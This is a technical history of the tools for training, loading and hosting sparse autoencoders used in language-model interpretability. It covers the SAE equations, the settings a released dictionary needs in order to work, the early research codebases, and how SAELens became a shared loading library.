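# Sparse autoencoder training and hosting tools: many repositories, a few shared ones, and the dictionaries that stopped working

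## What a released sparse autoencoder contains and what can make it unusable

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a language model, hoping to split those signals into parts a person can read. Since 2023, research groups have released thousands of trained SAEs, mostly as weight files on Hugging Face, a public site for models and datasets. Many of these groups also wrote their own training code. Shared tools from the same period include SAELens, a Python library for training and loading SAEs, and Neuronpedia, a website for browsing them. Both are now under an organisation called Decode Research. To use another group's SAE, a researcher needs the weights and a few facts about how the group trained it, but the weight file may contain none of those facts.

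### From activations to a dictionary

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. For every token, each layer computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called an activation. The residual stream is the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers use often, residual stream activations each contain 768 numbers.

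Interpreting single neurons, the individual numbers inside a layer, mostly fails. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons and found one that became active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a mixture of many neurons. This works as long as few concepts occur at once. An SAE is meant to recover those directions. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models really consist of such directions or whether the directions are just a convenient description after the fact.

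The standard equations appear in Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. For an activation x:

f = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder (top line) subtracts a fixed vector b_dec to centre the activation, multiplies by the matrix W_enc to get one number per latent, adds an offset b_enc, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. A latent is one unit of the SAE. Each latent has its own column in W_dec, which is a direction in the model's activation space, and the decoder (bottom line) adds up the directions of the active latents in proportion to their strengths in f. The result x̂ should be close to x. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

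L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The squared error measures how far the reconstruction is from x, S(f) penalises activity among the latents, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Without the penalty, or some other limit on activity, the network could reconstruct x well without separating it into distinct parts. Sparsity is usually measured by L0, the average number of latents active on a token. The trained weights and directions together are called a dictionary. Many authors use "feature" for what this report calls a "latent". *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses "latent" to distinguish the SAE's units from the concepts that the language model is thought to contain.

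SAEs differ mostly in σ and the penalty. A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and adds an L1 penalty on the sum of the strengths, which also shrinks the latents that stay active. TopK keeps the k largest values for each token and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied it to GPT-2 small and GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent a learned threshold, zeroes values below it and leaves the rest unchanged, with a penalty on the number of active latents. The two equations have barely changed, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still starts from them.

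### The size of one dictionary

Joseph Bloom's 2024 release for GPT-2 small, for example, contains twelve dictionaries. According to the model card, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, each dictionary has 32 latents for each of the 768 input dimensions, or 24,576 in total. The encoder and decoder matrices each hold 768 × 24,576 = 18,874,368 numbers. Adding 24,576 encoder offsets and 768 decoder offsets brings the total to 37,774,080 parameters. At 32 bits per parameter, each dictionary takes up about 151 MB, and the full set takes up about 1.8 GB.

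The widest Gemma Scope dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B have about a million latents, trained on activations of 2,304 numbers each. One such dictionary has roughly 4.8 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as the model itself, and takes up about 19 GB. A GPT-2 dictionary is easy to copy, but a full mirror of Gemma Scope requires a lot of storage.

### What a second user needs besides the weights

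To use a released sparse autoencoder, someone must at least know the exact model and version, the hook point, the activation scaling, the treatment of the start-of-text token, the context length, and the activation function, and have code that reads the file.

A dictionary has to be used with the model it was trained on, because the directions in W_dec are meaningful only in that model's activation space. Using a model of a different width causes an immediate error, but a chat-tuned version of the same model has the same width, so the mismatch causes no error. The damage in that case may be small. When Lieberum and colleagues ran dictionaries trained on the base Gemma 2 9B over text from the chat version, the model's prediction error rose only slightly more than with dictionaries trained on the chat version. The reconstruction error looked less favourable, though, and one model family is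 weak evidence for a general rule. Even the right model can produce the wrong activations. TransformerLens, a library for reading model internals, can re-centre GPT-2's weights in a way that changes its residual stream but not its predictions. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* advises that it is often best to switch this off. If a user leaves it on for a dictionary trained with it off, the dictionary receives shifted inputs.

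The hook point is the named place in the model where the SAE reads its activations. "Layer 5" is too vague, because the residual stream before the layer, the residual stream after it, and the output of its MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) are different vectors of the same length. The names also vary with the software. The place that TransformerLens users call `blocks.1.hook_resid_post` is `transformer.h.1` in Hugging Face's version of GPT-2. Gemma 2 normalises each sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so it also matters whether the SAE reads that output before or after normalisation. Lieberum and colleagues read the MLP output after normalisation, and the attention output before both the final linear step and normalisation.

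The size of raw activations can vary by orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so most groups rescale them before training. Gao and colleagues subtract each activation's mean and divide by its length, and a user has to do the same. The Gemma Scope team divided by a constant during training and then built that constant into the weights, so users don't need to rescale anything. Suppose a group divided its inputs by 50 and one latent ended up with an offset of −0.5. A token that contributes 0.3 leaves the latent off. Without the division, the same token contributes 15 and the latent fires at 14.5. The mistake is harder to spot with TopK, because exactly k latents stay active whatever the scale, so L0 looks normal.

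The centring vector b_dec causes a similar problem. Lieberum and colleagues subtracted b_dec from the input during training, then folded the subtraction into the encoder bias by replacing b_enc with b_enc − W_enc b_dec. Code that follows the standard equation would subtract b_dec a second time.

Many models receive a special token at the start of every text. Later tokens can attend to it, so adding or omitting it changes their activations. The activation on the special token is often unlike those on other tokens, and the Gemma Scope team excluded start, end and padding tokens from training. Averaging reconstruction error over all positions, including the start token, therefore tests those dictionaries on activations they were not trained on.

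Context length is the number of tokens the model processed at a time while the group collected activations. Gao and colleagues used 64 and Bloom used 128, although GPT-2 can process 1,024. Reconstruction error varies with token position even within the training range. In the Gemma Scope measurements, it started near zero and rose quickly over the first few tokens. The error can get much worse past the training range, as it does with Bloom's dictionaries after the 128th token.

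The matrices of a ReLU SAE and a TopK SAE can have identical names and shapes, so a user also needs to know the activation function and its k or thresholds. If a JumpReLU dictionary is run as plain ReLU, every latent whose value is positive but below its threshold activates, which produces the false positives that Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed the threshold to remove. The function in use can also differ from the one used in training. BatchTopK picks the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, which would make one token's latents depend on the other tokens in the batch, so SAELens saves such dictionaries as JumpReLU with a fixed threshold. Users can also change the function deliberately if they recalibrate the threshold to match. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) replaced TopK with JumpReLU after training so that each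 latent could be computed independently, and set the threshold so that an average of k latents were still active per token.

The last item is the code. Groups store the same settings under different names. *Sparse Autoencoder (SAE)*, a library from the research group OpenMOSS, uses `hook_point_in` and `top_k` and gives the width as an `expansion_factor`, while SAELens uses `hook_name` and `k` and gives the width directly as `d_sae`. Some groups store a matrix with latents as rows, others as columns. Somebody has to write a loader for each format, which translates one project's files and settings into another library's format.

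Releases differ a lot in how much of this they supply. A dictionary uploaded through SAELens comes with a `cfg.json` file that lists its training settings. The Hugging Face release *gpt2 small sparse autoencoders* has much less, consisting of files whose names give the model, width, site and layer. Its card adds the training data, a demo notebook and a note that the training code was Neel Nanda's, and users have to get the rest from that code. Even a good summary can be incomplete. The configuration on Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* page, which covers the first of Bloom's dictionaries, lists the hook point, context size, activation function and dataset, but has no field for scaling or the start-of-text token.

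### Training, loading and hosting

Tools for SAEs do three separate jobs, and a project that does one well may not attempt the others.

Training code runs the language model over a large body of text, collects activations, shuffles them and fits the SAE. The resources required vary widely. The SAELens developers say training a decent SAE takes hours on a single A100 graphics card, whereas Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 TiB of disk to store activations from eight billion tokens for one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Once training ends, the dictionary can run without this code, but the code is still useful as a record of what the group did.

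Loading and analysis code fetches the weights, rebuilds the two equations and connects them to a model, so that a user can see which latents are active on a sentence, or change one and see how the output changes. SAELens has a registry that maps a short release name to the right files, settings and loader. The SAELens developers wrote in their guide to version 6 that they expect most users to load SAEs rather than train them.

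Hosting means running each dictionary over a text collection in advance and publishing a dashboard for every latent. A typical Neuronpedia dashboard shows the passages where the latent is most active, the output tokens it promotes and suppresses most, and histograms of its activity (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*). It usually also has a short label, often written by a language model (automated interpretation). Bloom's twelve dictionaries alone need 294,912 dashboards. A host can publish dictionaries that others trained. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists dictionaries from Bloom, OpenAI and Apollo Research, among others.

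### Grades of unusable

A released dictionary is missing when its files are no longer where the group put them and no copy has turned up. Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4 and published a viewer for it but not the weights, so that dictionary does not count as missing.

A dictionary does not load when its files exist but current software stops with an error. A library may have changed its settings format, or the only loader may have depended on a package that no longer installs. The weights are intact, so a patient user can install old software or write a new loader. This grade of failure is annoying, but the user knows there is a problem.

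The worst case is a dictionary that loads but computes the wrong thing. Almost every mistake described two sections back can cause this, because the code runs whenever the array shapes match. An example on the SAELens front page, meant to show compatibility with any framework, passes an array of random numbers, 2,304 wide, through a Gemma Scope dictionary, and the code returns latents and a reconstruction as usual. Users can check a dictionary by measuring L0 and reconstruction error, or by replacing x with x̂ inside the model and measuring how much its predictions worsen, then comparing the results with the group's published figures. The comparison works only if the group published such figures and the user matches its text length and handling of special tokens.

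The boundary between a limited dictionary and an unusable one is a little fuzzy. A dictionary trained on a base model still computes the function the group trained when it is applied to a chat model, and so does one trained on 128-token sequences when it is applied to a long document. The group did not train either for those inputs, which limits its use but makes it unusable only if the group claimed it would work on them. Doubling b_dec or leaving out a threshold changes the function itself.

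A less serious loss occurs when the weights still work but the dashboards or labels are gone. A user can rebuild much of what is missing. The tokens a latent promotes can be computed from the decoder directions and the model's output weights, without any text. Recovering the top passages requires another run over a large text collection, ideally the original one. Labels are harder to restore, because new ones written by a language model may not match the old ones. If a paper refers to a latent by a lost label or a broken dashboard link, its claims become harder to check even though the latent still exists.

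## 2023 to early 2024: research groups write their own training code

Researchers wrote the first public SAE code because the original was not available to them. In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, used SAEs to recover known directions from simulated data. The method worked poorly on real models, and Conjecture kept the code proprietary. In June 2023 the post *[Replication] Conjecture’s Sparse Coding in Toy Models* provided a public reimplementation of the simulated-data experiment for others to test and extend. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai had each replicated it too, so this small experiment already had at least four implementations.

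### The sparse_coding repository

The public replication grew into `sparse_coding`, Hoagy Cunningham's repository on GitHub. An early README file, *Sparse Coding*, credits Logan Riggs with the first notebook. According to the file, Cunningham wanted a transformer as small as Conjecture's but found no open one, so he wrote instructions for training a substitute whose activations were 16 numbers wide. He could not install OpenAI's automated interpretation code, so he kept a copy in his own folder.

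By July the group was working on Pythia-70M, a small open model from the research group EleutherAI. Cunningham reported in *AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* (2023) that the latents scored higher on automated interpretation than every baseline tested, in one residual stream layer and one MLP layer. The full paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), came out in September and mostly covered the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The advantage over the baselines shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last one. Replacing Pythia-70M's activations with reconstructions also raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 25 to 40.

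Their SAE had fewer parts than the standard version:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of M is one latent's direction, scaled to length 1, and the decoder is M transposed. The SAE has no centring vector b_dec. Cunningham and colleagues tied the encoder to the decoder because they expected the direction that detects a concept to be nearly the same as the direction that represents it. Tying them also halves the memory an SAE needs.

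To train one, they ran the model over text from the Pile, a large public text collection, saved the activations at one layer, and then made one to three passes over 5 to 50 million of them. This took under an hour on a single A40 graphics card. Fifty million activations of 512 numbers each take up about 100 GB at 32 bits per number, which was small enough to save in full before training.

The code did not yet address dead latents, which never activate and so receive no training signal. The problem was worst in MLP layers, where a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons could have fewer than half its latents active enough to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues planned to re-initialise dead latents in future work.

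The repository did not stay active for long. SourcePulse's *sparse_coding* dates the last commit to about two years before April 2026, though this summary is machine-written and weak evidence for precise details. It also repeats a recommendation that users move to a package called `sparse_autoencoder`.

### What Anthropic published and what it kept

Bricken and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October 2023, about two weeks after Cunningham's group announced its paper. On 7 October, Robert Huben, a member of Cunningham's group, described the differences in *Comparing Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning to Ours*. The main difference was that his team studied the residual stream, while Anthropic's studied the activations inside the MLP layer. He thought both teams were pleasantly surprised to find the other doing similar work.

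Anthropic published a training recipe, including a procedure for replacing dead latents, and a website for browsing the latents of its one-layer model. It did not release the model, the trained SAEs or the training code, so anyone who wanted to check the result had to find a different one-layer model and write their own code from the recipe.

Some of the missing details spread through conversation. Researchers at Anthropic told Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, to avoid putting many tokens from the same prompt into one training batch. In *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* (December 2023), Arthur Conmy then tried to work out which parts of the recipe mattered, using the same model as Nanda. He ranked the SAE's width first and the replacement of dead latents second. Third was lowering the learning rate and raising it again, both at the start of training and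 after each replacement, a trick that isn't in Anthropic's paper. Shuffling tokens to separate those from the same prompt came last of five, and Conmy wondered whether it mattered at all. He based his ranking on L0 and prediction loss, which don't measure how easy latents are to interpret. Because it was still unclear which tricks mattered, two people following the same paper could easily write different code.

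### Nanda's one-layer replication

Nanda had a working replication by 23 October, which he described in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023). He used `gelu-1l`, an open one-layer model with 2,048 neurons, four times as many as Anthropic's model. His SAEs had 16,384 latents and trained on two billion tokens in about 12 hours on one A6000 GPU. He excluded a large group of very rarely active latents, looked at the first eight of the rest, and found that six seemed interpretable, which is encouraging, though the sample is tiny. He released two trained SAEs, a notebook for loading them, and training code that he described as very rough.

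Saving two billion activations of 2,048 numbers each would have taken about 16 TB at 32 bits per number, and Nanda did not have the space. Instead, he computed activations during training and kept them in a buffer, which he shuffled, drew batches from, and refilled whenever it was half empty. Samuel Marks and Joseph Bloom adopted this design in their own code.

Nanda also simplified the treatment of dead latents. Anthropic's procedure points them at inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly, but he gave new random weights to every latent active on fewer than one token in 100,000. About 60% of his latents ended up active on fewer than one token in 10,000, whereas one of Anthropic's SAEs had 4% dead and 7% very rare latents. He suspected that his shortcut caused the high share of rare latents, but he wasn't sure.

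Nearly all of these rare latents shared one encoder direction, and a second run from a different random starting point found the same direction. Templeton, Batson and Henighan at Anthropic later followed up on this observation in *Dying Features in Dictionary Learning*. The original team thus had a new finding to investigate because others had replicated its work on a different model, which is one argument for having more than one codebase.

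Nanda's code had a bug in how it normalised the decoder. When the encoder and decoder are separate, training can halve a latent's strength and double the length of its decoder direction, which halves the L1 penalty on that latent without changing the reconstruction. Developers prevent this by holding each direction at length 1. Nanda removed the part of each update that pointed along the direction but forgot to rescale the direction afterwards. Without rescaling, the direction still grows, because a sideways step of size s turns a vector of length 1 into one of length √(1 + s²), and these small increases add up over many steps. He warned that the error might have affected his other results.

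Cunningham tied the encoder and decoder matrices, but Nanda's experiment let them vary separately. The median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder directions was only 0.5, where 1 would mean they were identical. Nanda's explanation is that detecting a concept requires a direction that avoids interference from similar concepts, while representing it does not. A converter between the two designs would have to account for the extra matrix in Nanda's.

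### Two libraries for other people to use

Alan Cooney's `sparse_autoencoder` was an early attempt at a proper package that users could install with one command. Its entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source projects, *Sparse Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability*, dates the repository to 27 October 2023, four days after Nanda's post. The documentation, AI Safety Foundation's *Sparse Autoencoder*, lists interchangeable parts for building an SAE and a generator that collects activations through TransformerLens and stores them in memory or on disk. The package was not tied to one target model, and it mainly offered tools for training SAEs rather than a particular set of dictionaries.

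Cunningham also contributed to the package he recommended, opening seven of its 120 pull requests (proposed code changes), according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / ai-safety-foundation / sparse_autoencoder issue stats*. Cooney opened 92, so the package depended heavily on him. In a July 2024 copy of the index, the last recorded change was on 1 April 2024, and nobody merged a pull request in the year before November 2025. By then, both `sparse_coding` and the package recommended there were inactive.

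Marks's `dictionary_learning` lasted longer. He announced it on 5 December 2023 in the post "Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure", listed in LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*. The README from a later copy of the code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *dictionary_learning*, credits Adam Karvonen and Aaron Mueller as co-developers. The software reads activations through nnsight, a library that works with any Hugging Face model, whereas Cooney's code used TransformerLens.

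Marks released dictionaries for Pythia-70m-deduped, a version of Pythia-70M trained on text with duplicate documents removed. The set that the later README recommends has 19 dictionaries, one for the embeddings and one each for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. Each has 32,768 latents and was trained on two billion tokens. The files total about 2.5 GB and are on Hugging Face, while earlier sets are on the website of the Bau Lab, a university research group.

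Replacing one residual stream activation with its reconstruction raises the model's loss by 0.17 to 0.58, depending on the layer. Between 22% and 45% of the residual stream latents were active at least once in a test of 8,192 tokens. That test is too short to show that the rest are dead, since a useful latent may respond to something too rare to appear in it.

Development of *dictionary_learning* continued well after its first release. The README lists a trainer based on a December 2024 paper, and an undated SourcePulse snapshot of the repository shows a commit from two weeks earlier.

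### Bloom's twelve GPT-2 dictionaries

Joseph Bloom wrote his training code while Nanda and Conmy mentored him in a research programme. On 2 February 2024 he released Bloom (2024), *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, with the weights on Hugging Face and the code on GitHub. The release included one dictionary, with about 25,000 latents, for the residual stream entering each of GPT-2 small's twelve layers.

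Bloom's summary gives an L0 of 5 in the first layer, rising to about 70 in layer 9. His table of results gives 12.24 for the first layer, so the 5 may be left over from an earlier run. Replacing the original activations with reconstructions raised the model's loss from 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57. At least 80% of latents were alive in every layer, and 100% were alive from layer 6 onwards.

It is debatable whether a rise of almost 0.3 is small. One commenter pointed out that on the Pile, a rise of that size roughly equals the gap between Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B, and that Bloom had inserted only one SAE at a time. Another replied that the datasets and tokenizers differed too much for a direct comparison. Bloom agreed to soften his claim and said the scores were good compared with the team's previous results.

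Training had become much cheaper, too. A week earlier Bloom had needed 20 hours to train an SAE with 50,000 latents on a billion tokens. Now he needed three hours for half as many latents and 300 million tokens. He credited much of the saving to ghost gradients, a technique from Anthropic's January 2024 update that adds a loss term to push dead latents towards whatever the SAE is failing to reconstruct. (Anthropic had already moved on to a bigger model, as Jermyn, Conerly and colleagues, in *Features in an 8-layer Model*, describe.)

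Within a day, someone found a mistake in Bloom's implementation. For a dead latent, the code computed exp(ReLU(z)) instead of exp(z). A dead latent has a negative z, so ReLU turns it into 0, the exponential is always 1, and no correction reaches the encoder. Bloom ran more experiments and concluded that the dictionaries were still quite good, and that later layers had few dead latents mainly because he had made the SAEs smaller. The mistake affected only training, so users could run the released files unchanged.

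The dictionaries became a common starting point partly because researchers already knew GPT-2 small well and could use the full set of layers to follow a concept through the model. They were also easy to use. Bloom called his codebase "pretty crazy right now" but told users they could mostly ignore it, because one function call returned the language model, the SAE and a supply of activations. He also suggested beginner projects. Soon afterwards the developer of Neuronpedia put dashboards online for the first 3,000 or so latents of each layer, and later added the rest. By February 2025, nineteen other posts had linked to the announcement, although some of them may not have used the weights.

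Bloom's code outlived the release as well, since he developed it into the library that Bloom and Chanin (2024), in *SAELens*, maintain.

### Why one project's weights did not work in another

By February 2024 the five projects differed in almost every part of the process:

| Project | Activations | Dead latents | Decoder | Release format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sparse_coding` | saved before training | no treatment in the paper | tied to encoder, length 1 | code for reproducing the paper |
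| Nanda's replication | computed during training, shuffled buffer | fresh random weights | separate, length drifted from 1 | two SAEs with a loading notebook |
| `dictionary_learning` | computed during training, buffer after Nanda | Anthropic's replacement procedure | separate, length 1 | `ae.pt` with `config.json` |
| `sparse_autoencoder` | in memory or on disk | optimiser reset available | length 1 | Python package |
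| Bloom's code | computed during training, buffer of about 500,000 tokens | ghost gradients | separate, with a shared bias | `.pt` file with a loader class |

Differences in the last two columns can stop people from loading a dictionary, while those in the first two affect only how good it is. A `.pt` file uses PyTorch's general save format, which can contain almost any Python object, so two `.pt` files may have little in common. Marks's `ae.pt` contains only named arrays, and the training settings are in a separate text file. Bloom's loader could rebuild the SAE and choose the right language model from a single path, so it needed the settings along with the weights. His users also had to download his repository before they could call the loader. Code written for either format would fail on the other, even though the matrices in both served the same purpose.

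Renaming the arrays in a conversion was easy, but the layer numbers also had to be matched. Bloom numbered his dictionaries by the layer that the residual stream was about to enter, and Marks by the layer it had just left, so Bloom's layer 1 corresponds to Marks's layer 0.

Marks and Bloom ran into these problems when Marks tested Bloom's autoencoders for layers 1 and 7 with his own evaluation code. Their L0 figures agreed, but Marks measured a much worse loss after reconstruction. He thought there was a 50% chance that the bug was his. Bloom thought Marks might have read the wrong activations, included padding tokens, or used different text. Marks checked the activations, switched to the text Bloom had used, and still got a bad result for layer 1.

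Bloom then loaded one of Marks's dictionaries into his own code, and it performed terribly. Adding the decoder bias to the inputs seemed to fix it, so Bloom concluded that Marks's SAEs never subtracted that bias. Marks showed him the line of code that subtracted it. When Bloom tried the same fix on the other residual stream dictionaries, it helped some but not others. Marks suspected that Bloom had scrambled the bias during conversion, but they did not establish the cause in the discussion.

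Logan Riggs traced the original disagreement to context length, because Marks was testing on passages longer than the 128 tokens Bloom used. Marks got Bloom's numbers once he applied the same limit. His own Pythia dictionary did not perform worse on longer passages, perhaps because Pythia encodes token positions differently from GPT-2, or because he had trained on passages of varying length.

Bloom and Marks also measured error on different scales. Bloom divided the squared error by a measure of how spread out the activations were, while Marks's training code took the square root of the squared error, so a sparsity setting that worked in one codebase could not be reused unchanged in the other. When reporting the error, both averaged it over the width of the activation, which made the figure 768 times smaller for Bloom and 512 times smaller for Marks than under the usual definition. Marks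 suggested that future releases report the loss twice, once at the training length and once on passages of any length.

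## 2024 to July 2025: SAELens grows into a shared library

Joseph Bloom wrote his sparse autoencoder training code during MATS, a mentoring programme. One of his early README files survives in *MATS SAE Training*, a fork on GitHub (a copy of a repository under someone else's account). In it, he explained that he hadn't planned to share the code, but people had told him it was useful, so he would slowly turn it into "a more serious repo". He had written some tests early on and didn't know whether they still worked.

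### A personal codebase gets maintainers

The project's early commit messages, republished by the Python package security company Safety, read like private notes ("idk, probs good"). One mentions a typo that had thrown out half of the activations. After the GPT-2 release in February 2024, much of the work went into making the code safe for others to change. Bloom set up automatic tests. David Chanin then opened sixteen of the pull requests merged before the first package, about half of the total. He added type checking, more tests and a contribution guide, and his pull request 66 created the `sae_lens` package and a script that publishes new versions automatically.

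The first release under the new name, version 0.1.0, came out on 6 April 2024, according to *sae-lens* on the package index piwheels. The sample training script on the package's download page, PyPI's *SAE Lens*, still used the old name, logging its results to a project called "mats_sae_training_gpt2". By 17 April the PyPI page listed Bloom and Chanin as maintainers.

Curt Tigges was contributing by July 2024, when he co-wrote a revised tutorial listed in Safety's *Sae-lens*. The developers added him to the recommended citation in version 4.0.0 that October. In early February 2025, the README by Bloom and Chanin still named only the two of them as maintainers. A later copy adds Tigges and Anthony Duong but has no notice about version 6, so both probably became official maintainers between February and July 2025.

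The repository stayed on Bloom's personal GitHub account throughout this period and moved to Decode Research's in late October 2025, three months after version 6. The release notes in SAELens' *Releases* (2025) show that the developers corrected web addresses for the new repository on 27 October and updated the publishing settings the next day. On 1 November SAELens was the only public repository on the Decode Research account.

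The number of users seems to have grown faster than the number of people writing code. In December 2024 the repository had 484 stars (GitHub bookmarks) and 50 contributors, according to Snyk's *sae-lens* (2024). It had about 1,000 stars by November 2025, but only 58 contributors a month later (Bloom and Chanin). Stars are a weak measure of use, since people can star a repository without installing the package.

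Bloom's aims changed. In the first package's README, he wrote that the codebase would be useful mainly for letting people with little expertise train SAEs. Fifteen months later, when loading SAEs had become much easier, the maintainers expected most users to load ones that someone else had trained.

### What happens when a user loads a dictionary

In the first package, a user had to type a Hugging Face repository name and a file name such as `final_sparse_autoencoder_gpt2-small_blocks.8.hook_resid_pre_24576.pt`, download the file with a separate tool, and pass its location to Bloom's loader. This worked for Bloom's own files, but anyone with a dictionary from another project still had to convert it by hand, as Bloom and Marks had tried to do with each other's dictionaries.

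Bloom began a replacement, and Chanin finished it. They modelled it on the way TransformerLens loads language models, and judging by the order of entries in the change log from Safety, it appeared in version 1.3.0 on 3 May 2024. The current form of the call, here for a Gemma Scope dictionary, is:

```python
release_name = "gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical"
dictionary_id = "layer_12/width_16k/canonical"
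gemma_sae = SAE.from_pretrained(release=release_name, sae_id=dictionary_id)
```

The release name identifies the residual stream dictionaries for the base version of Gemma 2 2B. The SAE id selects layer 12 and a width of about 16,000 latents. "Canonical" marks the default among several dictionaries that Google trained for the same layer and width at different levels of sparsity.

The call then goes through four steps:

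1. SAELens looks up the release name in its registry, a text file named `pretrained_saes.yaml`. The entry gives the Hugging Face repository, and the SAE id leads to the right folder inside it.
2. The registry entry also determines which loader to use. Earlier code chose one through a chain of if-else conditions. In version 4.0.0 the developers replaced the chain with a lookup table and gave the loaders their own functions, as the change log from Safety shows.
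3. The loader downloads the files, gives the arrays the names and shapes that SAELens uses, and translates the settings. For Gemma Scope it also has to turn off the subtraction of b_dec, which the Gemma Scope team had already built into the encoder bias.
4. The user receives an SAE object with the same methods whatever the source. `encode` turns activations into latents, and `decode` turns latents back into a reconstruction.

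A shared format saves more work as the number of formats grows. Five projects need 20 one-way converters to read each other's files directly. If they all convert to one shared format, they need at most five, and analysis code written for the shared object works with every dictionary.

The format of the SAE id varies between releases. For Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries it is the hook point, such as `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre`, but Bloom and Chanin warn in a comment on an example in *SAELens Training* that this won't always be so. The Gemma Scope id above doesn't specify where in layer 12 the SAE reads, so a user has to get the hook point from the loaded settings. Version 4.0.0 added a function, `get_sae_config()`, that returns only the settings. Until version 4.1.1, about three weeks later, these could differ from the settings that `from_pretrained` loaded.

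Bloom's own files also needed converting after SAELens switched from single `.pt` files to folders in April 2024. Evan Anders, an outside contributor, wrote a function to convert the old files. Neuronpedia now takes Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries from a repository whose name ends in "Reformatted".

### How other projects' formats get in

Dictionaries trained with SAELens don't need a registry entry. Once a group uploads them to Hugging Face, anyone can load them by passing the repository's name as the release and the folder's path as the SAE id. Users can open a dictionary stored on their own disk with `SAE.load_from_disk()`.

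Other formats need a custom loader. Bloom and Chanin's documentation describes two types, one for files on Hugging Face and one for files on disk. Users can pass a custom loader directly to the loading function, so they don't need the maintainers' approval to use a private format. The maintainers ask people who write a good loader for another library to contribute it, and they offer help on a Slack channel.

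By early 2025 SAELens could load dictionaries from several outside groups:

| Dictionaries or format | Supported by | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Attention SAEs by Connor Kissane and Rob Krzyzanowski | 13 May 2024 | 2.1.1 |
| OpenAI's TopK SAEs for GPT-2 small | 31 July 2024 | 3.13.1 |
| Gemma Scope | 5 August 2024 | 3.14.0 |
| `dictionary_learning` files | 15 October 2024 | 4.0.0 |
| Llama Scope, a set for Llama 3.1 8B | around the end of 2024 | 5.x |

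Support was present by these dates, but some of it may have arrived earlier. The July 2024 release also added dictionaries for Pythia-70M. SAELens continued to add support for new formats after version 6, and a loader for dictionaries from the company Goodfire arrived on the same October day as the new web addresses.

When a project uses a new architecture, SAELens needs code for the new equations as well as a loader. The October 2025 addition of temporal SAEs shows how much work that can take. The contributor labelled the first commit "clauded", presumably because Anthropic's Claude had written the draft. Later commits renamed the weights, changed the file format, added a missing scaling factor, and repaired the encoder, which had no values when a dictionary used tied weights. The contributors also corrected the layer numbers of the Llama dictionaries and added an end-to-end test against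 the original implementation. Such a test can catch errors that a check of array shapes would miss, but it works only while the original code still runs.

People maintain the registry by hand, so it has ordinary clerical errors. In October 2024 the developers fixed a typo in an entry for layer 12 and corrected some Gemma Scope entries that used sparsity data from the wrong layer. Around the end of the year they corrected the width listed for some Llama Scope dictionaries, according to Safety. A mistake in a central list reaches every user, but so does its correction once they update. With separate conversion scripts, each user would have to find the mistake alone.

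### Versions 2 to 5

SAELens reached version 3 52 days after its first release, partly because its automatic publishing script sets the next version number based on the wording of commit messages. A message marked as a breaking change, one that may stop existing user code from working, raises the first digit. In May 2024, one developer left the marker off a change because a major release was due that week and he didn't want to keep raising the number. The project published more than 140 versions from 0.1.0 to 6.0.0.

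Version 2.0.0, released on 10 May 2024, added units to the names of two batch-size settings, according to Safety's change log. `train_batch_size` became `train_batch_size_tokens`, and `store_batch_size` became `store_batch_size_prompts`. In the first package's sample script, the former was set to 4,096 tokens and the latter to 32 passages of 128 tokens each, so both came to 4,096 tokens. The new names are clearer, but any script that used the old ones had to change.

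Version 3.0.0 followed on 28 May and reorganised the whole library. Earlier versions mixed code for using an SAE with code for training one, although people studying latents don't need training settings such as the learning rate. The developers created a separate training class and moved general code out of the training folder. The separation was incomplete at first, according to a commit message in the log from Safety. Under a rule set out in another commit message, the plain SAE class must store at least enough information to run. The developers therefore moved the activation-scaling setting into the basic configuration to keep it with the dictionary after training.

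The same release brought in HookedSAETransformer, which had been part of TransformerLens. This version of a TransformerLens model lets a user attach SAEs at their hook points and run the model with them in place. Kissane co-authored the change.

Attaching an SAE normally replaces the activation x with the reconstruction x̂, and this alone changes the model's predictions. HookedSAETransformer can avoid the problem by adding back the error, x − x̂. Suppose a user then increases latent i by an amount Δ. If d_i is that latent's decoder direction, the model receives:

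(x̂ + Δd_i) + (x − x̂) = x + Δd_i

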